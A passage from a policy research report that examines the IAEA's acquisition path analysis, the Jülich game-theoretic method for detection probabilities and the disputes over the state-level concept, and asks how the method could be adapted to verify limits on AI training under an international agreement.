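| Divert raw uranium resources, then refine, convert and enrich the uranium at hidden plants | 6.00 | 0.39 | 78% | 28% |
| An eight-step path that ends with misuse of a declared reprocessing plant | 12.00 | 0.19 | 64% | 16% |

A penalty of 1/9 means that a state caught on the easiest path loses only a ninth of what it would have gained by succeeding. The Jülich group did not derive this figure from evidence about governments, though some governments might weigh the loss that way. The column for *b* = 1/9 is best read as the old 90 per cent standard extended to less attractive paths. Such a low penalty also narrows the differences between the detection probabilities required for different paths. The last path is more than five times as long as the first but still needs a detection probability of 64 per cent,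 compared with 16 per cent if *b* is 1.

The method also uses the same value of *b* for every path, though a government might expect harsher consequences for running a hidden enrichment plant than for a discrepancy it could blame on bad bookkeeping.

### Combining several measures

Inspectors usually have more than one chance to notice a violation. They might miss the diversion of spent fuel but later find the hidden reprocessing plant. To obtain β for a whole path, the Jülich method multiplies the non-detection probabilities of all the technical objectives in use on all its steps:

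β for the path = β₁ × β₂ × β₃ × …

If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting the diversion on path A and a 40 per cent chance of detecting the reprocessing, the state has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of escaping both. The overall chance of detection is then 58 per cent, which exceeds the 50 per cent needed when *b* = 1, although neither objective would be enough alone.

This product rule assumes that the measures fail independently, so a state that escapes the first check is still as likely to be caught by the second as it would have been otherwise. The formulas contain no term for a weakness that the measures share, and such a weakness could make the true β much higher than the product. Analysts who use the rule therefore need a separate reason to believe that their measures are independent.

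### Equilibrium and effectiveness

With many paths and a limited budget, the inspectorate may be unable to pursue every objective at once. The Jülich method searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. A strategy may include chance, such as pursuing one objective in 60 per cent of cases and another in the rest.

Suppose that *b* is 1 and that inspectors have no useful way to detect the reprocessing on paths A and B. They can monitor the spent fuel, which gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting path A, or search for the hidden reactor, which gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting path B, but they can't do both. If they always monitor the spent fuel, the state can follow path B without any risk of detection.

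If the inspectors instead choose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of monitoring the spent fuel and a 40 per cent chance of searching for the reactor, the overall detection probability is 54 per cent on path A and 36 per cent on path B. These figures exceed the 50 and 33 per cent required, so the state does best by complying. The inspectorate has no reason to change its strategy either, because compliance is the outcome it most wants. This strategy deters the state only if it must decide before learning what the inspectors chose. If it could see them preparing to search for a reactor, it could still take the spent fuel.

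The authors then measure the effectiveness of a set of safeguards by the inspectorate's expected payoff at the equilibrium, *H*₂, after setting the loss from a missed violation, *c*, to 1:

Effectiveness = 100% + *H*₂

If the state complies and there are no false alarms, *H*₂ is 0 and effectiveness is 100 per cent. If it cheats with no chance of detection, *H*₂ is −1 and effectiveness is zero. Analysts can repeat the calculation with different spending limits to look for the cheapest set of objectives that reaches a chosen level of effectiveness.

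Figures between these extremes are harder to interpret. Suppose path A is the only path, *b* is 1, and the inspectorate's only option leaves β at 0.7. The state will cheat, because its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Effectiveness is 27 per cent if *a*, the inspectorate's loss from a detected violation, is 0.1, but 3 per cent if *a* is 0.9. The inspections and the chance of detection are the same in both cases. Users may choose any value of *a* that preserves the order of the inspectorate's preferences, so a score of 27 per cent does not mean that inspectors would catch 27 per cent of violations.

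In the case study, Listner and colleagues restricted the game to 21 of the 2,060 paths so that an analyst could also choose the technical objectives by hand. The selection ranged from the most attractive path to the one ranked 1,509th, but a real state could choose any path left out. The results also varied greatly with the assumed probability of detecting clandestine activity, and the group repeated the calculation with several values.

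Stein and colleagues later applied the method to details of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They concluded that it was useful for acquisition path analysis and identified possible improvements. The mathematics does not depend on nuclear material. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to arms control and disarmament, where a prohibited sequence of steps might lead to hidden weapons or another military capability.

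### Software that leaves more to the analyst

Other researchers use similar graphs without solving a game. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory built the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT), a prototype to demonstrate how software could support State-level safeguards. *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)* (Miller, Schaffer and colleagues, 2018) describes a directed graph based, like the Jülich one, on the IAEA's physical model. APAT brings together the information from a State evaluation, ranks the plausible paths and helps users plan verification. The Jülich software also recommends a combination of objectives that is optimal under the assumptions of its game.

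An analyst can also choose objectives without the game, continuing until every path reaches its required detection probability. Budlong Sylvester and colleagues proposed such a method in 2014, and Listner and colleagues consider its philosophy equivalent to their own. The 2014 method lets an analyst raise a path's priority when new information arrives, but another analyst might choose differently. The IAEA's Pathfinder, which Vincze and colleagues describe in terms of coverage goals and performance targets, appears closer to this approach than to the Jülich game.

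Outsiders have difficulty judging which calculations would help the IAEA most. Mummah (2025) built another graph tool in *State-Level Nuclear Fuel Cycle Simulations for International Safeguards Applications*, with facilities as nodes and materials as edges. The tool counts the ways to produce a given material and finds the shortest. Mummah then had trouble deciding what to add, because there was no further information about which measures the agency would find useful.

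### Estimating the chance of missing a hidden plant

A hidden plant could be anywhere in the country, so no calculation like the earlier one for a store of sealed containers is possible. Evidence of an undeclared import could turn up anywhere in the world. It may not even be clear what evidence to look for. Many specialists therefore considered it impossible to put a number on β for undeclared activity.

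The Jülich group wanted to estimate the probability of detecting activities in undeclared facilities because the IAEA has to divide one budget between declared and undeclared activities. Without such an estimate, managers would struggle to justify spending money on undeclared activities when they could calculate the benefit of another inspection at a declared plant. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, which Listner, Canty and colleagues presented at an IAEA symposium in October 2014, proposes four approaches as starting points for further research.

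The analogy approach is the simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting undeclared activity. If all the available measures at declared facilities achieve a non-detection probability (β) of 10 per cent, analysts assume that all those available against undeclared activity, such as studying open sources, achieve the same. If the IAEA applies only half of the measures, the detection probability falls from 90 to 45 per cent. The paper acknowledges that these figures are almost impossible to validate. The scaling also conflicts with the product rule, under which two independent halves, each with a 45 per cent chance of detection, would together have a chance of about 70 per cent rather than the 90 per cent originally assumed.

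*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) still uses the analogy. It sets a parameter in its detection model to match the 90 per cent standard for detecting the diversion of significant amounts of material, and infers a non-detection rate of about 10 per cent for undeclared enrichment. But the old standard described inspections of known material, so it is not evidence about how often anyone finds a secret enrichment plant.

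The Bayesian approach starts with the probability that a state is carrying out a hidden activity and updates it as information arrives. If *A* is the activity and *B* the information, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*A* given *B*) = P(*B* given *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*B* given *A*) P(*A*) + P(*B* given not *A*) P(not *A*)].

The inspectorate raises an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen threshold, and β is the chance that a real activity raises no alarm. The physical model lists signs of each activity and how strongly they point to it, which gives analysts some of the input. They would need expert judgement to estimate how often the same signs appear in a state with no covert activity. P(*A*), the probability of the activity before any information arrives, is the hardest number to find.

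That starting probability can determine whether evidence triggers an alarm. Suppose a sign appears in 80 per cent of cases with a hidden plant and 10 per cent of cases without one, and the alarm threshold is 30 per cent. If analysts start at 1 per cent, the sign raises the probability only to about 7 per cent, so there is never an alarm and β is 100 per cent. If they start at 10 per cent, the sign raises it to 47 per cent and triggers an alarm, so β is 20 per cent. To avoid discrimination, the IAEA would have to use the same starting probability for every state, which the authors admit hardly reflects reality. Stomps (2025), in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge*, uses a newer Bayesian form of path analysis and notes that detectability is subjective and can change over the long term.

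A frequentist estimate comes from counting past cases:

β = undetected violations / (undetected violations + detected violations)

This avoids asking experts for a probability, but few violations are known, as the paper points out. The estimate is also biased, and more cases of the same kind would not remove the bias. A violation that inspectors missed is counted only if someone later discovers it by other means, as happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. If inspectors had detected three violations and missed one that later came to light, the estimated share of missed violations would be 25 per cent. If two more were still secret, the true share would be 50 per cent.

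AI verification researchers can collect more cases by testing a detection method on sites they already know. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) discuss a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every known data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four below that size. Their estimates of what is detectable assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. They conclude that a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, and that public information gives little basis for estimating what intelligence agencies could find. The program's success at finding visible buildings is therefore weak evidence about β for a hidden one.

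The process approach divides the work of analysing information into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating. It estimates an error probability for each stage and treats an error at any of them as enough to miss the violation:

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

If each of the five stages has a 5 per cent chance of losing the crucial evidence, the total chance of missing it is about 23 per cent. The formula differs from the product rule for separate measures because all five stages have to work, whereas one measure can succeed after another has failed. It again assumes that errors are independent, but an overworked team might make mistakes at several stages for the same reason.

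This is probably the most useful of the four for managing an inspectorate, because it can show where the work is going wrong. A manager could plant test evidence and see whether it reaches decision-makers. This test would reveal less about planning and collection, since a hidden facility may produce no sign that anyone thought to look for. The method still needs a number for those stages.

None of the four gives a dependable value of β for an undeclared site, but analysts can still calculate what value they would need. In the case study, the path that diverts feed material to a hidden enrichment plant needs a detection probability of 83 per cent. If inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, they need about a 57 per cent chance of finding the hidden plant, assuming independence. If they raise the chance of detecting the diversion to 80 per cent, they need only about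 a 14 per cent chance of finding the plant. Experts who cannot say whether the true chance of finding it is 20 or 40 per cent may still agree that 14 per cent is achievable and 57 per cent is not.

Better accounting at declared facilities would not help when every step of a path is clandestine. On path B, the state mines its own uranium and uses only hidden plants, so detection depends entirely on the measures whose β is hardest to estimate.

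## What the IAEA's experience shows about the method's weaknesses

Several governments shared the Jülich group's concern about discrimination. In 2012, the year the group began presenting its method, they criticized the State-level concept at the IAEA's Board of Governors. They feared that plans tailored to each state would give IAEA staff too much room for political or subjective judgement.

### Why governments objected

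A tailored plan can greatly reduce how often a state is inspected. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it may apply integrated safeguards, a combination of inspections and protocol access that allows fewer visits to less sensitive plants. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the IAEA is satisfied that the state has no secret reprocessing, it can cut inspections of the reactor from four a year to one. A government that still had four inspections a year while its neighbour had one would want an explanation.

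The IAEA had written plans for individual states since 2001 without serious opposition. Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, interviewed former officials and diplomats to find out why opposition arose later. In 2010 the IAEA's head of safeguards, Herman Nackaerts, called for further work on the approach, which led many governments to think it was new. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations, largely on the basis of US intelligence, and some governments disliked the IAEA's use of such intelligence. Then, in June 2012, the annual safeguards report described the State-specific factors and the evaluation groups in more detail than before.

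Russia was the most prominent critic. Its delegation accused IAEA staff of making safeguards decisions "behind closed doors". Rockwood, who handled the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA until 2013, found this surprising because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state with no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms.

The dispute widened in September 2013 at the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2013), Iran held that the Board had to approve the concept before anyone applied it. Argentina thought it applied only to states under integrated safeguards, and Switzerland thought it was too early to encourage its use everywhere. Two days later, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2014), Russia proposed text under which only objective factors would determine safeguards. Saudi Arabia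 wanted an assurance that the resolution did not endorse the concept. Cuba, Colombia and Venezuela wanted the General Conference to decide on the IAEA's next report about the concept, while Australia warned member states against micromanaging the staff.

Some governments also suspected that the IAEA would use the concept to get access that only an additional protocol provides. A few questioned whether it could look for undeclared material at all under a comprehensive agreement. Rockwood answered that the negotiators of the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state reports. If the critics were right, a state without a protocol could stop the IAEA from investigating signs of a hidden plant, and safeguards might return to the practice under which the IAEA missed Iraq's programme.

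### The IAEA's answer

IAEA staff held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, and that August the IAEA set out its rules in the supplementary document. Staff may use only the six State-specific factors, so they may not add a seventh for a state they distrust. The committee reviews and the internal guide to path analysis were meant to keep treatment uniform. The IAEA also stated that it did not aim to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. On the question of foreign intelligence, it replied that the great majority of its information comes from the states themselves and from its own inspections. States send it about 700,000 accounting entries a year.

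By September 2014 some governments were satisfied. The IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015) shows that South Africa was ready to proceed on the basis of the assurances, while Brazil wanted the General Conference to list them, including the one that path analysis involves no judgement about a state's intentions. Argentina still had technical and legal concerns, and Egypt wanted the resolution to refer to the assurances more specifically.

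Russia asked for another report. It also wanted the IAEA to defend its information in open discussion at the Board for certain findings of undeclared activity, namely those about states that had no protocol and that the IAEA considered uncooperative. The United States objected that the proposals went well beyond the assurances the Board had received.

A Russian amendment would have made material accounts the primary basis for the IAEA's conclusions, which could have narrowed the agency's work. Australia rejected the amendment, and Canada suggested limiting it to conclusions about the diversion of declared material. The distinction matters because inspectors could not have found Al Tarmiya in any set of accounts.

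The General Conference has continued to endorse the 2014 clarifications. The IAEA reported in 2025 that the previous year's resolution had welcomed them again.

Suspicion about intelligence persisted, however. In October 2014 Russia's representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, complained that governments had to trust the staff's choice of information. Mayhew considers the fear unfounded and points out that the IAEA quickly found that information the United States had used to justify invading Iraq was inauthentic. That case shows that IAEA staff can contradict a powerful member, though they may not always do so.

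### The factors that stayed in dispute

Mayhew found that three of the six factors caused most of the argument: the technical quality of a state's accounting system, the state's cooperation, and the IAEA's past experience in that state.

Some governments thought the first of these would count against developing countries, which are less likely to have advanced accounting systems. One state that was about to move to integrated safeguards feared that it would lose the broader conclusion if it was assessed poorly. Mayhew replies that a weak national system means more work for inspectors than a good one, and perhaps an offer of technical help. But Mayhew concedes that an overstretched IAEA might, in theory, be unable to do the extra work one year and so fail to renew the conclusion.

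Cooperation is harder to measure. The IAEA narrowed it to conduct that staff can observe, such as whether reports arrive on time, how quickly the state answers questions, and whether inspectors get their visas. Mayhew thinks this makes cooperation quantifiable enough. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, looked for numerical measures and concluded that state-specific factors as a whole cannot be meaningfully quantified, although some of their elements can. The two views are compatible, because staff can record a forty-day visa delay but someone must still judge how many extra inspections it justifies.

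Staff may also have to judge a government's motives again at this stage. Cooley and Moran note that a state may cooperate poorly because it lacks money, skill or legal authority, or because it is unwilling. The IAEA usually responds first with training, but if the state is unwilling to improve, the Director General may inform the Board. Staff therefore have to decide which explanation is right. The state may get more inspections until its cooperation improves.

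The IAEA's examples of the third factor, past experience, include power cuts that affect electronic equipment, delays in shipping samples, and the number of anomalies that inspectors have not yet resolved.

Six years later, Bytchkov and Cooley still found it unclear how staff assessed the factors for a particular state (*IAEA Safeguards System*, a product of a Russian–US expert dialogue). A state cannot read even its own plan, so it cannot check whether another country in a similar position gets similar treatment. The secrecy does have a benefit, because a violator who read the plan would learn which steps inspectors watch least.

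The idea that the IAEA uses the state-level concept to judge governments has also persisted. *State-level Concept Under Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement and Article II* (2023) presents the concept as a way to judge a state's non-proliferation credentials, although Cooley and Moran had ruled out using the factors for that purpose.

### Differences between evaluation groups

Two evaluation groups can follow the same rules in good faith and still treat similar states unequally by writing different plans for them. Bytchkov and Cooley warned that the results of path analysis depend on each group's judgement of what a state can do and how long it would need to develop a missing capability. Because the same group also handles the later stages, a mistaken assumption can affect all of them.

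Some variation between state-level approaches is deliberate. Renis and Aparo explain in *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches* that the IAEA has come to tailor its approaches more closely to each state. An outsider may not be able to tell whether two approaches differ because the states have different fuel cycles or because different teams developed them.

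The workload also grew quickly. According to Mayhew, the IAEA finished updating its 53 existing approaches in 2016, then developed approaches for 62 states in 2017. Of those states, 57 lacked the broader conclusion, and staff had less assurance about undeclared activity there.

In July 2018 the IAEA reported to the Board on what it had learned from updating and using approaches for states under integrated safeguards. Two years later Bytchkov and Cooley were still asking the agency to compare the approaches with each other, and they noted that nobody had assessed them independently. They also reported that a 2019 paper by IAEA officials had acknowledged concerns about how the groups worked and how thoroughly they reviewed and documented their findings. There appears to be no published measure of how far the groups' plans differed.

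In response, the IAEA expanded peer review of annual plans and State evaluations in 2019, according to IAEA (2020). It also updated the template for State evaluation reports so that groups had to record whether their path analysis was still valid and how effectively inspectors had carried out the planned measures.

The revision of 2019 to 2023, which Vincze and colleagues call the SLA (State-level safeguards approach) Improvement Project, went further. The revised method includes standard methods for estimating times and a procedure for setting performance targets, both of which Bytchkov and Cooley had recommended.

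The IAEA reported consistent and reproducible results, which is encouraging, but it was assessing its own work. The report also covers only states with the broader conclusion, and groups may find it harder to agree about a state with more unanswered questions.

### How long a path takes

In the political dispute, governments objected relatively little to the factor that covers a state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities. But this factor determines the paths, and Cooley and Moran include the time estimates in it. At the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) reviewed historical evidence and proposed methods of path analysis, and questioned the objectivity of judgements about both capability and completion time. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) warned that time estimates can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards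 less effective and less efficient. Inspectors may neglect a path if the estimate is too long, or spend effort on it that would do more good elsewhere if the estimate is too short.

Iraq's programme shows how hard it is to estimate the time a state needs. Even after inspectors had gained wide access, the low and high ends of Davis and Kay's estimate of the time Iraq still needed were a year apart. An analyst working before 1991 would have had to make the estimate without knowing that Al Tarmiya existed or which process Iraq was using there.

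Iraq also worked on several enrichment methods at once. Mayhew lists electromagnetic separation, gas centrifuges, lasers and chemical enrichment. Assessing each path separately can understate the chance that at least one will soon succeed. If four projects each had an independent 20 per cent chance of success within two years, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. The true figure might be lower, because the projects would compete for the same engineers and money.

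Small errors in time estimates matter most near a cut-off. Bytchkov and Cooley explained in 2020 that the IAEA treated a path as technically plausible if the state could obtain a significant quantity in five years or less. One group might estimate four and a half years for a path and keep it, while another might estimate five and a half and drop it. In the earlier four-path illustration, a longer estimate for the secret mine could remove the fourth path and leave reprocessing tied for first place again. The revised procedure has a class for paths of five years or more, so a long estimate need not remove a path.

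The two-year limit for near-term paths can still cause problems, because the estimate for a single step can decide whether a path falls within it. On a hypothetical path, the state spends 6 months preparing material, then builds a hidden plant, then spends 4 months processing the material. The table shows how the result depends on the estimated time to build the plant.

| Time to build the plant | Total if the steps follow one another | Total if preparation and building overlap |
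|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 19 months (near term) | 13 months (near term) |
| 12 months | 22 months (near term) | 16 months (near term) |
| 18 months | 28 months (medium term) | 22 months (near term) |

With an 18-month estimate, the path is medium term only if the state finishes preparing the material before it starts building. A government in a hurry would probably do both at once. Analysts who add up the time for each step could therefore set too low a coverage goal for the path, even if each estimate is right.

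Renda and colleagues proposed four ways to improve the estimates. Analysts would need a sounder basis for calling a path technically plausible. They would formally consider the intrinsic difficulty of each process and assess the uncertainty in the information they had collected. They would also get guidance on influences, possibly foreign help, that the existing factors leave out but that may change how long a path takes.

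Kim and colleagues also discussed whether algorithms should replace human judgement in path analysis. They considered the question contentious and wanted evidence before it was settled. An algorithm would apply the same rule every time, but somebody would still have to supply the time and difficulty estimates it used.

The IAEA's standard processing times give the estimates a firmer common basis. However, if the standard time for a process is a year too long, every group that relies on it will make the same mistake in every state. Reviewers who compare the groups' plans may miss the error because the plans are consistent. If groups made their own estimates, they would sometimes disagree, which could be unfair to states but would alert reviewers to the uncertainty.

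### Consequences for a new inspectorate

An inspectorate for an AI agreement might face the fairness objection early, and from its most powerful members. If its staff judged countries by capability, they would find the most routes to undeclared frontier training in countries with many AI chips and experienced engineers, above all the United States and China. The IAEA's experience offers little guidance here because the agency does not apply full acquisition path analysis to either country. Negotiators could reduce the risk of a later dispute by specifying in the agreement which factors staff may consider.

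A new AI inspectorate would also need rules for using foreign intelligence. The IAEA can compare a tip from one government with decades of nuclear material accounts and inspection results. A new inspectorate would have few records of its own, so it would probably rely more on intelligence and be more influenced by the governments that supplied it.

To test consistency, the inspectorate could give two teams the same information about a country and ask them to list the routes independently. A route that only one team found would deserve more attention than a disagreement about ranking, because inspectors cannot prioritize a route that nobody has listed. The teams could start with an invented country, as the Jülich group did, so that they could publish the results without revealing a real inspection plan.

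Staff could rank the technical objectives twice, once using the shortest credible time estimates and once using the longest. Objectives near the top of both rankings would be sound priorities even if experts could not agree on a single estimate. The estimates would need frequent revision because more efficient training methods could shorten a secret run even if the country acquired no more chips.

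## What must be defined before the method fits AI training

Researchers have tried path analysis on a treaty that the IAEA would not verify. In November 2014, a working group of European safeguards specialists met at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, and looked for ways to cheat on an imaginary agreement about nuclear warheads. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer et al., 2015) describes the exercise. Three of the paper's six authors belonged to the Jülich group.

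### A trial run with warheads

In the Ispra scenario, two nuclear-armed states agree to cap their total stocks of warheads and to deploy no more than 500 each. Both keep everything they need to make and field weapons. On the example path, one state takes warheads from its declared reserve and loads them onto aeroplanes also declared as reserves. Its deployed force rises from 500 to 660 without building anything new. The treaty allows the state to hold the spare warheads and aeroplanes, so the state breaks it only by putting them together.

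The exercise showed that analysts cannot apply the method properly until the parties agree what inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA can organise its analysis around one significant quantity and a deadline. Allen and colleagues give the deadline as four weeks, close to the strictest of the IAEA's timeliness goals. Warhead treaties have no agreed equivalents. One extra warhead among 500 would hardly change the military balance, but it might indicate much larger cheating. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest considering two quantities. Finding the smaller one would count as a detection, and the larger one, enough to threaten a party's security, would determine how quickly inspectors must detect cheating. Both might need to change as arsenals shrink.

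Inspectors must also be able to check whether an object meets the definitions. Secrecy makes it hard to confirm that a declared object is a warhead, or that another object is not. A treaty that distinguishes deployed from reserve warheads is of little use if inspectors cannot tell them apart.

An AI agreement would be more like this scenario than like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main parties would keep their chips, engineers and existing models, and a party could violate the agreement by combining permitted things in a forbidden way.

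### Where a route ends and what lies along it

In the nuclear case, an acquisition path ends with weapons-usable material. The natural counterpart for AI is a finished set of weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, from a training run that the agreement forbids or that the state failed to report. The analysis excludes what the state then does with the model, just as it excludes weapon design in the nuclear case.

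Negotiators could instead end the route at a dangerous capability, such as skill at designing biological weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) considered this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of AI far more capable than people. They would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so they limit the number of training operations instead. Analysts can then say where a route ends without agreeing on how dangerous the resulting model is, but some routes will end at harmless models, and a training run below the limit might produce a dangerous one.

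The nodes of the Jülich graph are forms of nuclear material. For AI, the nodes could be, for example, loose chips, a working cluster of chips, a partly trained model and the finished weights. The four types of edge apply fairly well to AI training. A state could divert chips from a declared site, misuse a declared data centre, import chips without reporting them, or train at a hidden data centre. The graph would also need a second starting point, because a state may begin with an already trained model.

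### Counting operations or counting chips

The draft treaty offers two candidates for a significant quantity. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10²³. Separately, any group of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. The ban is strict by current standards, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

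Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to fit the limits on operations. Sixteen H100 chips running low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² (monitoring starts) | Time to 10²³ (ban on further training of older models) | Time to 10²⁴ (ban on new training runs) |
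|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow for most violators who wanted to train a new model from scratch. But a violator could use one to break the ban on further training of an older model in about ten weeks. The limit on unmonitored cluster size is therefore less effective at enforcing the limit on training when a state starts with an existing model.

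A limit on operations is closer to what the agreement is meant to control, but inspectors can count operations only on chips they monitor. They could not count them at a hidden site. Chips must be in place before training begins, so a limit on chips gives inspectors something to find earlier. But a chip limit doesn't help inside a large declared data centre, where thousands of chips may be lawfully running existing models for customers. The largest known data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. On the assumptions in the table, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. An agreement would probably need the limit on operations for declared sites and the limit on chips everywhere else.

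The two quantities from Ispra are useful here. A hidden cluster of 17 H100s is no threat, but finding it would show that a state had broken the rules, so 16 chips could serve as the quantity for detection. The larger, strategically significant quantity would be enough chips to finish a banned training run before other states could respond. That would be roughly 100 chips if those states needed about four months to respond, or roughly 1,000 if they could respond in 12 days.

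### How soon is soon enough

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals for detection on the time a violator needs. Deadlines set the same way for AI would be very short. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a banned run in 12 days, so monthly inspections might come too late. Inspectors would have a better chance if the deadline applied to assembling the cluster, which has to happen before training and probably takes longer.

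Late detection is less useful for AI training than in the nuclear case. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a system which detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Daley also argues that the size of run to detect, the probability of detecting it and the deadline for doing so are partly political choices. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but seismologists chose neither number. Negotiators could use path analysis to work out what a given deadline would require of inspectors, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

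Training time is not the only period that matters, because other states also need time to respond before a secret programme changes the balance of power. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Two countries pause frontier development, and the one that is six months behind then resumes in secret. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that begins later moves faster. If it began after two years, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

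In the model, cooperation lasts until monitoring costs either country more than it gains from the agreement. A shorter response time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and the cost becomes too high when the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never start cooperating. Gan assumed most of the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable because it depends only on a growing stock of chips, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep shortening its deadline even if every state complied.

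Some violations might happen too quickly for any inspection schedule to catch. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement kept Iran about a year away from a weapon. For AI, he writes, a specific but important change might take hours or even seconds, such as switching off a safety feature that slows down automated research. He adds that the most dangerous activities may still take months, and that nobody knows yet. A technical objective for detecting training would not cover changes like switching off a safety feature, so negotiators would have to decide whether an AI agreement should cover them.

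### Grading difficulty, time and cost

Measures of difficulty, time and cost, like those in the Jülich method, worked less well at Ispra, because a state with nuclear weapons already has the skills and has paid for most of the equipment. Difficulty depended mainly on how much a state had to coordinate and conceal. The specialists thought cost might not matter much to the decision.

Cost would probably be a weak guide for AI too, at least for large states. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, not counting the building and electricity. That would hardly deter the United States or China, though it might matter to a small country. Difficulty grades would have to reflect other obstacles, such as buying chips without leaving records or recruiting engineers unnoticed. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands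 or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so it might attract attention if a few of them suddenly disappeared from public work.

Time is the most difficult of the three. The Jülich formula treats a slow step as unattractive, but the Ispra group pointed out that a slow, stealthy build-up may suit some governments better than a quick one. A state trying to exceed 10²⁴ operations could use 1,000 chips for 12 days or 100 chips for four months. The smaller cluster would draw less power and be easier to hide, but inspectors would have longer to find it. Analysts would do better to rank the routes twice, once for a government in a hurry and once for a patient one, rather than average the two cases into a single grade.

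### Where the nuclear analogy fails

When a state takes plutonium from a store, the accounts can show the shortage. Training a forbidden model doesn't use up chips, so inspectors could count every chip before and after the violation and find none missing. In this respect a data centre is more like the research reactor in the IAEA's example than like the uranium that goes into it, because inspectors have to know what happened inside. A state that escaped detection once could also train its next model on the same hidden cluster.

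The weights present the opposite problem, because copying them leaves the original where it was. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), another MIRI paper, notes that the weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers save many copies during ordinary training, and no known method would let a state prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a few. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium late can still weigh it and compare it with the amount missing, but they could seize one copy of a model without knowing how many remained. For AI, detection is therefore useful almost only if it comes before the end of the route.

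Existing models can shorten a route, much as a store of separated plutonium shortens an acquisition path. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so the draft treaty has a lower limit for further training. Barnett is more worried about models that can do AI research, because running them could produce more efficient training methods without a large training run that inspectors could detect. A baseline inventory would therefore have to cover models as well as chips, although nobody could count the copies.

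Computation also lacks a counterpart to radiation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and radioactive. Training a model uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does every other kind of computing. Swabbing the walls of an empty data centre would not show an inspector whether anyone had trained a model there.

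The chip supply chain partly makes up for this. Brundage considers it much easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain, because the most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. This advantage applies to new chips. Barnett expects tracking them to be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

Ordinary activity would also hide violations. The Ispra paper warned that many signs of a secret weapons programme are routine in a state that has nuclear weapons. Large purchases of chips, new data centres and the hiring of experienced engineers would be suspicious in a country with no AI industry, but they happen constantly in the United States and China.

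### A significant quantity that keeps shrinking

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a weapon in ten years as it is now. But the number of operations needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a fixed limit on operations permits more capable models every year.

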